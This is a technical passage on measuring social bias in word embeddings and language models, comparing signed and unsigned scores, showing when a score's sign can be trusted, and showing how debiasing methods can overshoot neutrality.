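Suppose that a word has probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for groups A, B and C, and that the reference is one third each. The residuals are +0.167, −0.033 and −0.133. Because the probabilities and the reference shares both sum to one, the residuals always sum to zero, and averaging them over the groups gives zero for every word. An analyst can instead average each group's residuals over a list of words. With two groups and a half-and-half reference, the residuals are d/2 and −d/2, so they contain the same information as d.

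Another solution is to subtract the probabilities in pairs. In the same example, A is 0.20 above B and 0.30 above C, and B is 0.10 above C. The number of pairs grows quickly, from three for three groups to 45 for ten. Many of these differences are redundant, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

Residuals and pairwise differences can have opposite signs for the same stereotype. If the stereotype names group B, B's residual of −0.033 suggests that the association is slightly anti-stereotypical. But the word is closer to B than to C, so the association is stereotypical when B is compared with C alone. A stereotype label for several groups should therefore specify the comparison as well as the group, for example "B more than C" or "B more than the average group".

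The sign of a residual can also depend on which groups the analyst includes. If groups A and B have association strengths of 0.30 and 0.20, dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so A has a residual of +0.10. Adding a third group with a strength of 0.50 changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and the residual for A falls to −0.033, even though the embedding is unchanged and A still has a higher probability than B. Pairwise signs avoid this problem because adding a group never changes which of two existing groups has the higher probability.

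For lists of words, Schröder and colleagues suggest calculating skew and stereotype either for every pair of groups or for each group against all the others combined. If the groups are weighted equally, the difference between one group and the average of the rest has the same sign as that group's residual from an even split. With three groups, the difference is 1.5 times as large as the residual. For group A, the difference is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the residual is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17.

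Combining all the scores into one number loses information about the individual associations. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) extends WEAT to any number of groups and shows that the result is a mixture of simpler associations, each between one target list and one attribute list. With three groups, there are nine associations, three between matching pairs of lists and six between mismatched pairs. A high total could come from a strong association in one matching pair or from unusually weak associations in mismatched pairs.

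### Averaging pairwise comparisons

In *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, Li, Khot and colleagues (2020) compared as many as 69 nationalities in pairs (2,346 possible pairs). They gave question-answering models a short text about two people and a question that the text does not answer. A signed score for each pair shows which person the model favours, and averaging a group's scores against all the other groups gives one signed score for each group and attribute.

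The sign of a single comparison can be misleading, because the order of the names affects the scores. One text said that Gerald lived in the same city as Jennifer, and the question was "Who was a hunter?" The model scored Jennifer at 0.73 and Gerald at 0.26. But when Jennifer's name came first, it scored Gerald at 0.54 and Jennifer at 0.45. It also scored Jennifer higher when the question was who could *never* be a hunter, so part of her higher score had nothing to do with hunting.

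Li and colleagues therefore average each person's scores over the two orders and subtract the corresponding average for the negated question. This gives about +0.16 for Gerald and −0.15 for Jennifer. The final score is half the difference, about 0.16 in favour of Gerald, whereas the original question seemed to favour Jennifer.

Scores can still cancel when averaged over opponents. Suppose a model's scores favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 0.20. Every group then averages zero, even though the scores clearly favor one group in each pair. This can happen when the model is asked about each pair separately, but not when group probabilities are calculated once from an embedding, because those probabilities put the groups in a single order.

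A model that answers at random also has an average near zero, and Li and colleagues accept that it counts as fair under their score. To compare whole models, they drop the signs, take the largest absolute score across attributes for each group, and average these values over the groups. This prevents many small scores from diluting a few large ones, but it emphasises extremes and no longer shows which groups the model favours. They also count how often each group wins, ignoring the size of the wins, to check that a few outliers do not account for the result.

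### A signed and an unsigned score for the same stereotype

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, recommend a signed score for single stereotypes and an unsigned one for summaries. They work with the probabilities that language models assign to sentences, not with embeddings. They start from a common test that compares two sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". The test takes the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of "are good at math" after each group's name, and subtracts one average from the other.

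In Llama 3.1 8B, the values were −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls". The difference, −0.33, suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths. But for "are bad at math", the values were −3.26 and −2.78, and the difference of −0.48 suggests that it also associates girls with being bad at maths. Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested, across several models and four languages.

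Their signed score subtracts the second difference from the first:

B = −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15

The positive result means that the model associates being good rather than bad at maths more closely with boys than with girls. The general preference for "Girls" cancels out because it affects both differences. In WEAT, a lean shared by both target lists cancels out in the same way. As Stepanova and colleagues remark, many later tests of language models still compared groups but no longer compared attributes.

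The paper gives three reasons not to average the bias score B over many stereotypes. Positive and negative values would cancel. B has no fixed range, so differences in how models split text into tokens could distort comparisons between models. And with more than two groups, it is unclear whether to average the comparisons between groups or take the largest.

The unsigned score avoids these problems by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. The calculation has three steps:

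1. For each group, use softmax to turn the log-probabilities of the two attributes into a probability q for the stereotyped one. For boys, q is 0.527 for "good" rather than "bad", and for girls it is 0.490.
2. Average q over the groups, which gives 0.509.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between each group's probabilities and the average, in bits, and average the results.

For boys and girls, the score is about 0.001 bits. It is zero when every group has the same q, and it cannot exceed 1. Like the distances in DivDist, it has no direction. Unlike DivDist with a half-and-half reference, it compares each group with the model's own average. A model that gave every group the same high probability of being good at maths would therefore score zero.

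With two groups, the two scores are closely related. If q differs only slightly between the groups, then

I ≈ p(1 − p)B² / (8 ln 2)

where I is the mutual information and p is the average of q. The derivation writes the two values of q as p + ε and p − ε. For small ε, B is about 2ε / [p(1 − p)], while I is about ε² / [2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)]. Substituting ε from the expression for B into the one for I gives the formula. The square removes the sign, so +0.15 and −0.15 both give about 0.001 bits.

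Because the unsigned score, mutual information, is roughly proportional to the square of B, averaging it gives more weight to a few strong associations than averaging |B| does. If p is one half throughout, two stereotypes with B values of 0.30 and 0 have about twice the average mutual information of two stereotypes at 0.15, although the average |B| is the same. Scores in bits are also hard to interpret. Two groups with q values of 0.55 and 0.45 differ noticeably, but their mutual information is only about 0.007 bits.

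Stepanova and colleagues checked whether the scores depend on wording by splitting the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves and comparing the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.62 for mutual information, 0.63 for the average of |B| over pairs of groups, and 0.68 for the largest |B|. Mutual information is therefore no more stable than the scores that drop the sign of B. The reasons to use it are its fixed range and its treatment of several groups.

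Their comparison of languages shows why the signed score is still needed. For stereotypes about people from particular regions, many of the models had lower mutual information in Russian, Spanish and Chinese than in English. The attributes therefore depended less on the group in those languages, but mutual information alone cannot show whether the remaining associations follow the stereotypes or reverse them. Reporting the average positive and negative parts of B would show this for pairs of groups.

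With more than two groups, the signs can come from the residuals, which are each group's q minus the average. If three groups have q values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the average is 0.50 and the residuals are +0.10, 0 and −0.10. The mutual information is about 0.019 bits, and it would stay the same if the groups swapped values. Only the residuals show which group the model links most closely with the stereotyped attribute.

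## When the sign can be trusted

The sign of a measured score is an estimate, just like its size. Suppose that "nurse" has a true d of 0.03, a slight lean towards women, and that measurement adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error is below −0.03 about 27% of the time, which makes the measured d negative and "nurse" appear to lean towards men.

The chance of a wrong sign depends only on how large the true d is compared with the error:

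| True d divided by the error's standard deviation | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Anyone who computes d from a published embedding with the same word lists gets the same number. Error arises when that number is used to represent something more general, such as the text behind the embedding or gendered words that are not on the lists. To estimate this error, an analyst has to vary whatever could have been different, by retraining the embedding, swapping in other words, or resampling the text.

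Retraining an embedding with a different random seed usually changes its bias scores little, and other sources of error are larger. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings, differing only in random seed, for each combination of three text collections and two training methods. Most words had acceptably consistent scores. In one set of embeddings trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of all words had a reliability below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words.

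### "Direction not established"

A simple precaution is to calculate an interval around the score and report a direction only if the interval excludes zero, and otherwise to report "direction not established". With a standard deviation of 0.05, the usual 95% interval extends 0.098 on either side of the measured d. If the true d is 0.03, the analyst reports "direction not established" 91% of the time, the correct direction 8.7% of the time and the wrong direction 0.5% of the time.

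A word marked "direction not established" may still lean towards one gender. A measured d of 0.03, for example, has an interval from −0.07 to +0.13, which is compatible with a clear lean towards women or a smaller one towards men. To call a word neutral, an analyst could decide in advance the largest lean that is too small to matter, say 0.05, and check that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

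The few results that reach significance can still have the wrong sign or an exaggerated size. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type S (sign) and Type M (magnitude) errors. In the example, about 6% of the significant results have the wrong sign, compared with 27% of all measurements. The significant results also have an average size of 0.12, four times the true value, because a d this small reaches significance only when the error is large.

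Two papers suggest other ways to set the threshold. Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, propose a test that does not assume a difference of exactly zero, which they consider unrealistic, and that detects differences more often at the same error rate. If the true d is never exactly zero, only one direction can be wrong. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of reporting that direction can then use a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96. In the example, this raises the chance of reporting the correct direction from 8.7% to 15%. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. For embeddings, that might mean reporting a direction only when the whole interval lies beyond 0.05. Testing against a minimum seems better for an audit, because a lean of 0.001 probably has no consequences.

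### Noise makes sizes too large

Random error raises a signed score as often as it lowers it, so the average of many measurements is about right. Errors don't cancel this way in absolute values, because an error in either direction moves a neutral word's score away from zero. If the true d is 0, the expected |d| is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation of the error, so a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an expected |d| of 0.04. With the same error, a word with a true d of 0.03 has an expected |d| of 0.047, but at a true d of 0.20 the inflation is negligible.

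Measuring more words does not remove the inflation. For 100 neutral words with independent errors, the average d will usually be within 0.01 of zero, while the average |d| will stay close to 0.04. An embedding trained on little text could look more biased than one trained on a lot, simply because its vectors are noisier.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they measure how much two patterns of brain activity differ. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) explains that the estimated distances are too large on average because the calculation squares the noise. To correct for this in embeddings, an analyst could measure d twice, in embeddings trained on separate halves of the text, and multiply the two values instead of squaring one. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the product averages to the square of the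 true d, which is 0 for a neutral word.

### Ten random answers

*From Language to Country to Valence*, a multilingual audit, calculates how large an unsigned score can get by chance. It measures the choices of language models, not embeddings. The audit used 12,000 items based on Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, and asked six models to choose ten times between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version of each. If X is the number of stereotypical choices, the score for an item is

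B = |X − 5| / 5

An unsigned score over ten choices is 1 whether all ten are stereotypical or all ten are anti-stereotypical. An even split scores 0, but a model that chose at random would split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Its expected score is 63/256, or about 0.246.

Many of the audit's results are close to that value. The English gender score averaged 0.247 across the six models, with individual models ranging from 0.172 to 0.345. The three models with downloadable weights averaged more than 0.246 in every language, and the three proprietary ones averaged less in 11 of 12 cases. A score below 0.246 means that the choices were more evenly split than coin tosses would be, not that the model preferred anti-stereotypical answers. This is possibly because the audit balanced the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would split its answers evenly regardless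 of content.

The unsigned score expected by chance also depends on the number of answers. With 100 answers per item instead of ten, it would be 0.080, so audits with different numbers of repetitions are not directly comparable. The signed version, (X − 5)/5, has an expected value of 0 for random choices, however many answers there are. The audit has 1,000 items for each language and category, so the average signed score of a model choosing at random would have a standard deviation of 0.01, which is low enough to make even a small overall lean visible.

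### The choice of gender pair

Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not a shift in the zero point, the score that a neutral word gets. The choice of gendered words can cause such a shift. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, took 320 professions in the Google News embedding and measured each with ten gender pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". They used three scores:

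- The raw cosine difference.
- The relational inner product association (RIPA), which subtracts one gendered word's vector from the other's, scales the result to length 1, and takes its dot product with the target word's vector.
- The Neighbourhood Bias Metric (NBM), which takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours from a list of gender-neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

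They treated each gender pair as an annotator that labels every profession male or female, and measured agreement between pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also compared the singular and plural forms of 230 professions. Finally, they counted how often switching pairs changed a score by at least one standard deviation of common words' scores.

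| Score | Agreement on direction between the ten pairs | Agreement between singular and plural | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | 0.45 | 0.46 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 0.52 | 66% |
| NBM | 0.29 | 0.56 | 71% |

The word "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female when scored by cosine difference with "she" and "he". When scored by RIPA, "surgeon" leans male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". With either score, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Chance alone would produce such agreement for only 0.2% of them, so the signs are not meaningless, but a single pair is a poor basis for labelling a word anti-stereotypical.

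Zhang and colleagues explain the disagreement geometrically. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives one gender direction, and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives another. Across the ten pairs, these directions have an average cosine of 0.5, which is high for an embedding but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If a word's vector points in a random direction, two gender directions 60 degrees apart give it opposite signs with a probability of 60/180, or one third. Words with scores near zero are the most likely to change sign, but a shift of a full standard deviation can also reverse the sign of a word with a moderate lean.

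The scores also make mistakes on words with a known gender. For 13 pairs of animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster", the cosine difference had an average kappa of 0.42, equivalent to the correct sign for 71% of the words. Some errors may be excusable, since "lion" can mean either sex. For personality traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as masculine or feminine, kappa was only 0.17. Those labels may be out of date, so this result is weaker evidence against the scores.

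Averaging scores over several gender pairs makes the sign more reliable. Du and colleagues found acceptable consistency across 23 pairs. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings because Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the average over all the pairs, not of each pair. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable, even if the average correlation between pairs is only 0.09. Single pairs can therefore disagree often while their average is fairly stable. If the correlation between pairs were 0.5, averages over two separate lists of ten pairs would have opposite signs for about one word in seven, compared with one in three for two single pairs.

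A longer list does not settle which score to use. Du and colleagues report that the same three scores generally failed to agree, although the correlations between them ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. This may be because the agreement measure was based on how a word's score varied across gender pairs, which is harder to reproduce than the overall order of the words.

### The choice of attribute words in WEAT

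WEAT is also sensitive to word choice, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, demonstrate with words that have no obvious gender. They compared "door" with "curtain", using one attribute word for each gender:

| Attribute words | Effect size | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "masculine" against "feminine" | +2 | 0 | "Door" is more male than "curtain" |
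| "girlish" against "boyish" | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| "woman" against "man" | +2 | 0 | "Door" is more female than "curtain" |

The effect sizes are all at the limit of the scale because each target list has only one word. WEAT divides the difference between the two words' scores by their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the size of the difference. The result is therefore always +2 or −2, even when the difference is as small as the 0.071 in the last row.

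The p-values are just as uninformative, because two words can be divided into two lists in only two ways. The p-value is 0 if the original order gives the higher score and 0.5 if it doesn't. Real WEAT lists usually have at least eight words, which makes such extreme results much less likely. But "masculine"/"feminine" and "woman"/"man" would both be reasonable pairs for a gender test, and they give "door" opposite directions.

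Ethayarajh and colleagues designed RIPA partly to avoid this problem. They expected that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would make a negligible difference. When Zhang and colleagues made that change, the direction of the bias changed for 91 of the 320 professions (28%).

### Word frequency

The frequency of the gendered words can also shift the zero point. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for cosine differences under idealised conditions. In the embeddings they consider, the length of a word's vector depends on the word's frequency, and a cosine divides by that length. Suppose a target word's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "she" and "he", so it leans towards neither before the division. If the vector for "she" has length 4 and the one for "he" has length 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, and the word appears to lean towards women.

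They add that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. Pronouns aren't equally frequent. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million uses of "he" in Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she".

Valentini and colleagues tested whether the frequency of the target word also affects its score. They trained embeddings on about 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia with two common methods, GloVe and word2vec's skip-gram. They scored each of about 222,000 words by its average cosine similarity to eight female words minus its average cosine similarity to eight male words. Frequent words tended to lean male with both methods, and rare words tended to lean female with GloVe.

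Frequent words might really appear in more male contexts. To rule this out, the researchers made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its context, so an accurate score should show no associations. But words that appeared more than about 10,000 times still leaned male with both methods, and rare words still leaned female with GloVe. The log ratio of word counts had no clear relationship with frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

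The experiment is convincing evidence that embeddings can produce a gender lean from frequency alone. It is less clear how much this matters for a particular word. The researchers call many of the shifts large, but they divide each average by the spread of the scores. If shuffling makes the scores cluster tightly, a small shift in cosine can still be large by this measure. Words with weak real associations are the most likely to get a wrong sign.

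An interval based on different random seeds would not reveal the problem, because every training run would have a similar shift. One remedy is to subtract a word's average score in shuffled copies of the text, but this requires access to the text and several more rounds of training. Comparing a word with others of similar frequency is easier, but it also removes any real tendency for frequent words to appear in male contexts.

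Training can also reverse the direction for individual words. Under the same idealised conditions, RIPA is proportional to a log ratio of word counts, so Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare each word's association in Wikipedia with its association in the trained embedding. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values indicate an association with women. "Architect" went from −0.063 to +0.162, so a slight association with women in the text became an association with men in the embedding. Their table lists the change for "architect" as 0.099, which is the difference between the absolute values, but the signed score changed by 0.225.

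### Averaging before testing

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) argue in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* that WEAT and MAC give false confidence because they average the cosines and then treat the averages as if they were raw data. Averaging discards the number of cosines and how much they varied.

Suppose male names are closer than female names to eight career words by an average of 0.05. The gap could be 0.05 for every career word, or 0.40 for one and 0 for the other seven. Only the first case gives much reason to expect a similar result with other career words. WEAT's p-value doesn't reflect this difference, because the test rearranges the target words and leaves the attribute words as they are.

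Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak support the argument with a simulation. They drew random cosine distances for 16 target words and 16 attribute words from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the data contained no bias. They picked out an unusual result with an effect size of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.0086. They report that in 10,000 further simulations without bias, about 38% of the effect sizes were at least as extreme.

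The 38% figure is hard to reconcile with WEAT's formula. For 16 words with independent, normally distributed scores, an effect size of at least 1.27 in either direction should occur slightly less than 1% of the time, which agrees with the p-value of 0.0086. The plot's axis also runs to 5, although WEAT cannot exceed 2, so the simulation may have used a different formula. Even so, with lists this short, about one test in eight would give an effect size of 0.8 or more, conventionally called large, if there were no bias. The argument about discarded variation doesn't depend on the simulation.

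### A hierarchical Bayesian model

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's alternative keeps every cosine distance as a separate data point. They compare group words, such as "she" or "muslim", with four kinds of attribute: those that a stereotype links to the group, those from stereotypes about other groups, neutral words about people, and unrelated neutral words. The method works as follows:

1. For each group word, the model has four unknown averages, one for each kind of attribute.
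2. The averages for each kind vary around an overall average for that kind. This makes the model hierarchical, because what it learns about one group word affects its estimates for the others.
3. Before seeing the data, the model assumes that the overall averages are probably near 1, the distance between unrelated words, with a standard deviation of 0.3.
4. The data update these assumptions and produce a probability distribution for each average. The researchers report the narrowest range that contains 89% of the probability.

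They applied the model to three embeddings, trained on Google News, Reddit and the texts used for GloVe. The ranges were wide, and the differences between kinds of attribute were mostly small. For religion, stereotypical attributes were not systematically closer to the matching religion than to the others in any of the embeddings. For gender in the Reddit embedding, the average distance from gendered words was about 0.6 for gender stereotypes and about 0.9 for neutral words. But gendered words were about as close to stereotypes about the other gender as to stereotypes about their own. The embedding clearly linked gendered words with gender stereotypes, but the results did not establish the direction of the link.

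The researchers compared kinds of attribute by checking whether their ranges overlapped, which they admit is crude. Suppose the average distance is 0.60 for matching stereotypes and 0.66 for the others, each with a standard deviation of 0.025. The 89% ranges are 0.56 to 0.64 and 0.62 to 0.70, which overlap. But if the errors are independent, the probability that the matching stereotypes are closer is about 95%. An analyst interested in the sign should calculate that probability directly.

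The model may also be overconfident because it has averages for group words but none for individual attribute words. It therefore treats the distances from "violent" to "mosque" and from "violent" to "quran" as separate evidence. If "violent" has an unusual position in the embedding, both distances will reflect it. Adding an average for each attribute word would account for this.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also recommend longer word lists. Their model can estimate uncertainty with short lists, but they note that an earlier method based on general statistical bounds would need more than 11,903 data points for a 95% interval on the WinoBias data.

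Hierarchical models can change the sign of an anti-stereotypical word's score, because they pull uncertain scores towards the average. Suppose that occupations have an average s of +0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between occupations, and that "librarian" has a measured s of −0.05. If the standard error of that measurement is 0.10, the model's estimate for "librarian" is +0.07, so the sign changes. If the standard error is 0.02, the estimate is −0.03 and the sign stays negative. Pulling scores towards the average is sensible when most exceptions are noise, but it can hide a real exception that was measured imprecisely. Publishing the raw score and its standard error next to the model's estimate would let readers see when the model has changed the sign.

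## Judging debiasing and testing scores against outside data

Debiasing methods try to weaken the social associations in an embedding, either by altering its vectors or by changing the text it represents. An analyst judges a method by comparing scores before and after debiasing. The goal is an s near zero for each word, which a method can miss by correcting too much or too little.

Suppose "nurse" starts with an s of +0.20. These are four possible results of a correction:

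| Result | s afterwards | Change in s | Change in \|s\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly neutral | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Reversed | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Reversed and stronger | −0.30 | −0.50 | +0.10 |

A magnitude measure gives the reversed embedding the same score as the original, so the correction looks useless. An analyst who treats a lower signed score as better overrates the reversal instead, ranking both reversed results above the nearly neutral one. The second result is the best because its score is smallest in size, while the sign of the third shows why it failed. A correction that had no effect probably needs replacing, but one that overshot might work at half the strength.

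The change in s is not enough either. If a word starts at a positive score s₀, a change of Δ brings it closer to zero only when

−2s₀ < Δ < 0

If debiasing changes a word's signed score s by −0.10, a word at +0.20 improves to +0.10, but a word at +0.04 moves to −0.06, which is further from zero. A report on debiasing therefore needs the signed scores before and after. For a long list, the average of |s| and the number of words that changed sign would be a reasonable summary. A change of sign is not necessarily a failure, since a word that moves from +0.20 to −0.01 is now practically neutral.

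### Word vectors pushed past neutral

In *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022) reversed a gender association by repeating a correction too many times. They trained word embeddings on sentences from Wikipedia edits and estimated how much each sentence raised or lowered the size of a WEAT score. Then they trained the embeddings further on the sentences that lowered it and undid the effect of those that raised it. On the test of gender, career and family, 10 to 100 updates could make the embeddings neutral. After 1,000 updates, the embeddings linked men with family and women with careers.

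This happens because the sentences that best reduce a bias are rarely neutral themselves. For the test of gender and mathematics, one of the most useful sentences was about a programming language that appeals to female students. Further training on such sentences keeps pushing the embedding in the same direction, and nothing stops it when the bias reaches zero.

Silva and colleagues also compared their method with the one that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, which removes a gender direction from the vectors. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for an embedding trained on sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten to be more neutral:

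| Test | Original | Method of Bolukbasi and colleagues | Method of Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and career | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Gender and mathematics | +0.66 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Gender and arts | −0.82 | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| Race and pleasantness | +0.55 | +0.71 | −0.07 |

A lower score is not better in two of these rows. In the career test, the older method gave a nearly neutral embedding an anti-stereotypical lean. Silva and colleagues suggest that the method fails here because the gender direction it relies on no longer describes the bias well. In the arts test, the order of the word lists makes a negative score fit the stereotype, with men closer to science and women closer to the arts, so the rise from −0.82 to +0.09 was a large improvement.

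In another experiment, the researchers instead tried to make the biases worse, to check that they had found the right sentences. Most scores moved as expected, but the race score went from +0.53 to −1.72 in one embedding and from +0.55 to −1.61 in the other. They call the reversal curious and conclude that the overall bias had clearly grown. It grew in size but changed direction, since the embeddings started with European-American names closer to pleasant words and ended with African-American names closer to them. A table of absolute values would have made the experiment look like a complete success. One possible reason for the reversal is that the estimates of each sentence's influence hold only for small changes, and these changes were large.

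### Adding a debiasing sentence

A simpler correction is to add a sentence to the text before embedding it. Uriot (2024) tried this with 19 models in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*. The basic text was a request for information about a person with a given occupation. To debias it, Uriot added that the person's gender was unknown. In two other versions, Uriot specified that the person was a woman or a man. For each of 48 occupations, Uriot checked whether the text was closer to female terms such as "she" and "aunt" or to male ones.

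The added sentence often pulled all the occupations, including "electrician" and "plumber", towards the female terms. Uriot calls this an "over-compensating effect". Seven of the models have a published value of 1.0 for gender, which apparently means all 48 occupations were closer to the female terms. If the added sentence had worked, about half the occupations would have matched their stereotypes.

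This is a skew towards women rather than a reversal of every stereotype, so the average of s could be near zero if female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped occupations were weighted equally. The debiasing would then look like a complete success.

Uriot's table makes overshoot hard to distinguish from failure. Each value for the debiasing text is either the share of occupations that match the stereotype or the share that are closer to the female terms, whichever is larger. A value of 0.85 could therefore mean that the debiasing text had very little effect or far too much.

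In four of the seven models with a value of 1.0, the added sentence probably didn't cause the lean. Without it, these models matched the stereotype for 38% of the occupations. Uriot's list has 18 female-stereotyped occupations and 30 male-stereotyped ones, so a model that placed all of them closer to the female terms would match 18 of the 48, or 37.5%. The four models still placed every occupation closer to the female terms when the text stated that the person was a man.

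A small search experiment with the model UAE-Large-V1 is clearer evidence of overshoot. The plain query was closest to texts that mentioned no gender, then to texts about men, then to texts about women. The debiasing query reversed the order of the two genders, with texts about women closest, then the neutral texts, then texts about men. Uriot proposes searching twice, with a female and a male version of the query, instead of looking for a neutral one. In the example, this found all 15 relevant texts, while a plain search limited to ten results missed some.

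### A signed decrease is not always a reduction

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for language models' answers in *Beyond Bias Scores*. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which one answer fits a stereotype, one names the other group and one is "unknown". To reduce bias, they steered the models by removing a chosen direction from each model's internal activations while it ran. By convention, a lower BBQ score is better, but they call a fall in the score a "signed decrease" and reserve "absolute-bias reduction" for a move towards zero.

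The difference matters in their own results. These are some of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose text contains the answer:

| Category | Before steering | After steering | Signed score | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | +0.066 | −0.005 | Lower | Smaller |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.065 | +0.019 | Lower | Smaller |
| Nationality | −0.013 | −0.040 | Lower | Larger |
| Race and ethnicity | −0.023 | −0.051 | Lower | Larger |
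| Religion | +0.017 | +0.075 | Higher | Larger |

Signed scores fell in eight of the 11 categories, but four of those eight moved away from zero. The average signed score went from +0.016 to −0.004, close to the ideal of zero, even though the average absolute score rose from 0.027 to 0.032.

Questions whose text does *not* contain the answer have another problem. Their score is the product of two numbers:

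score = share of questions answered × (2p − 1)

Here p is the share of stereotypical choices among the answers that name a group. A model that always chooses "unknown" scores 0. "Unknown" is the right answer to these questions, but a steered model may also choose it when the text does contain the answer. In a test of 1,500 questions whose text contained the answer, steering wrongly changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown".

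The product can also barely change while the preference for stereotypical answers grows. For religion, the score went from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions answered fell from 0.845 to 0.485. Dividing each score by the corresponding share shows that the preference rose from about 0.09 to 0.15.

Embeddings have no "unknown" option, but debiasing can similarly shrink the raw cosine difference by making a word less related to people in general. If it lowers a word's cosines with women and men from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.03 and 0.02, the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but the cosine with women is still 1.5 times the cosine with men.

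### The parallel in bias amplification

Research on bias amplification compares a model's predictions with its training data instead of with parity, and researchers in that field have also debated whether scores should be signed. In *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), "directional" refers to which variable affects the other, not to the sign of the score. In a model that labels photographs, a person's gender may affect which objects the model detects, or the objects may affect which gender it predicts.

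In their example, a model appeared to exaggerate the link between men and keyboards. In the training data, 70% of images with keyboards showed men, but the model predicted a man in 78%. Among images of men, 0.32% contained keyboards, but the model detected keyboards in only 0.20%. The fault was therefore in the gender predictions, not the object detection.

The metric also has a sign, which comes from a separate part of the formula. For each pair of a group and a task, such as women and cooking, let Δ be the model's rate minus the rate in the training data. Let c be 1 if the pair occurs together more often than chance in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score is

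cΔ + (1 − c)(−Δ)

This multiplies Δ by +1 or −1, much as the stereotype label does in s. The score is positive if the model strengthened the association in the data and negative if the model weakened it.

A wrong label reverses the sign here too. An earlier metric, from *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), labelled an object male if men appeared in more than half of its images. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so the metric labelled ovens male. But men appeared in about 71% of all the images, so ovens were associated with women. The model predicted too few men with ovens, which strengthened that association, but the metric recorded a 0.10 reduction in bias.

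The choice of reference can also change the sign of the score. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations and compared the same predictions with several references. The amplification was +0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 relative to Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to the US workforce.

*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) argues for dropping the sign. Its metric, Multi, covers combinations of labels, such as unloading something indoors, and averages absolute values. One reason is that signed values can cancel. In one of the paper's tests, changes of +0.61 and −0.60 gave an overall score of about 0. The other reason is that a signed score has no obvious ideal value, while the ideal with absolute values is clearly 0. For example, women appear in 52% of the images of typing in one dataset, and a model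 with a negative score would predict too few women typing, which could reinforce a stereotype about women.

These are good reasons not to treat the lowest signed score as the best, but the absolute value has a cost. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, show it with a few lines of algebra. Multi replaces Δ and −Δ in the formula with their absolute values, and these are equal, so

c|Δ| + (1 − c)|−Δ| = c|Δ| + (1 − c)|Δ| = |Δ|

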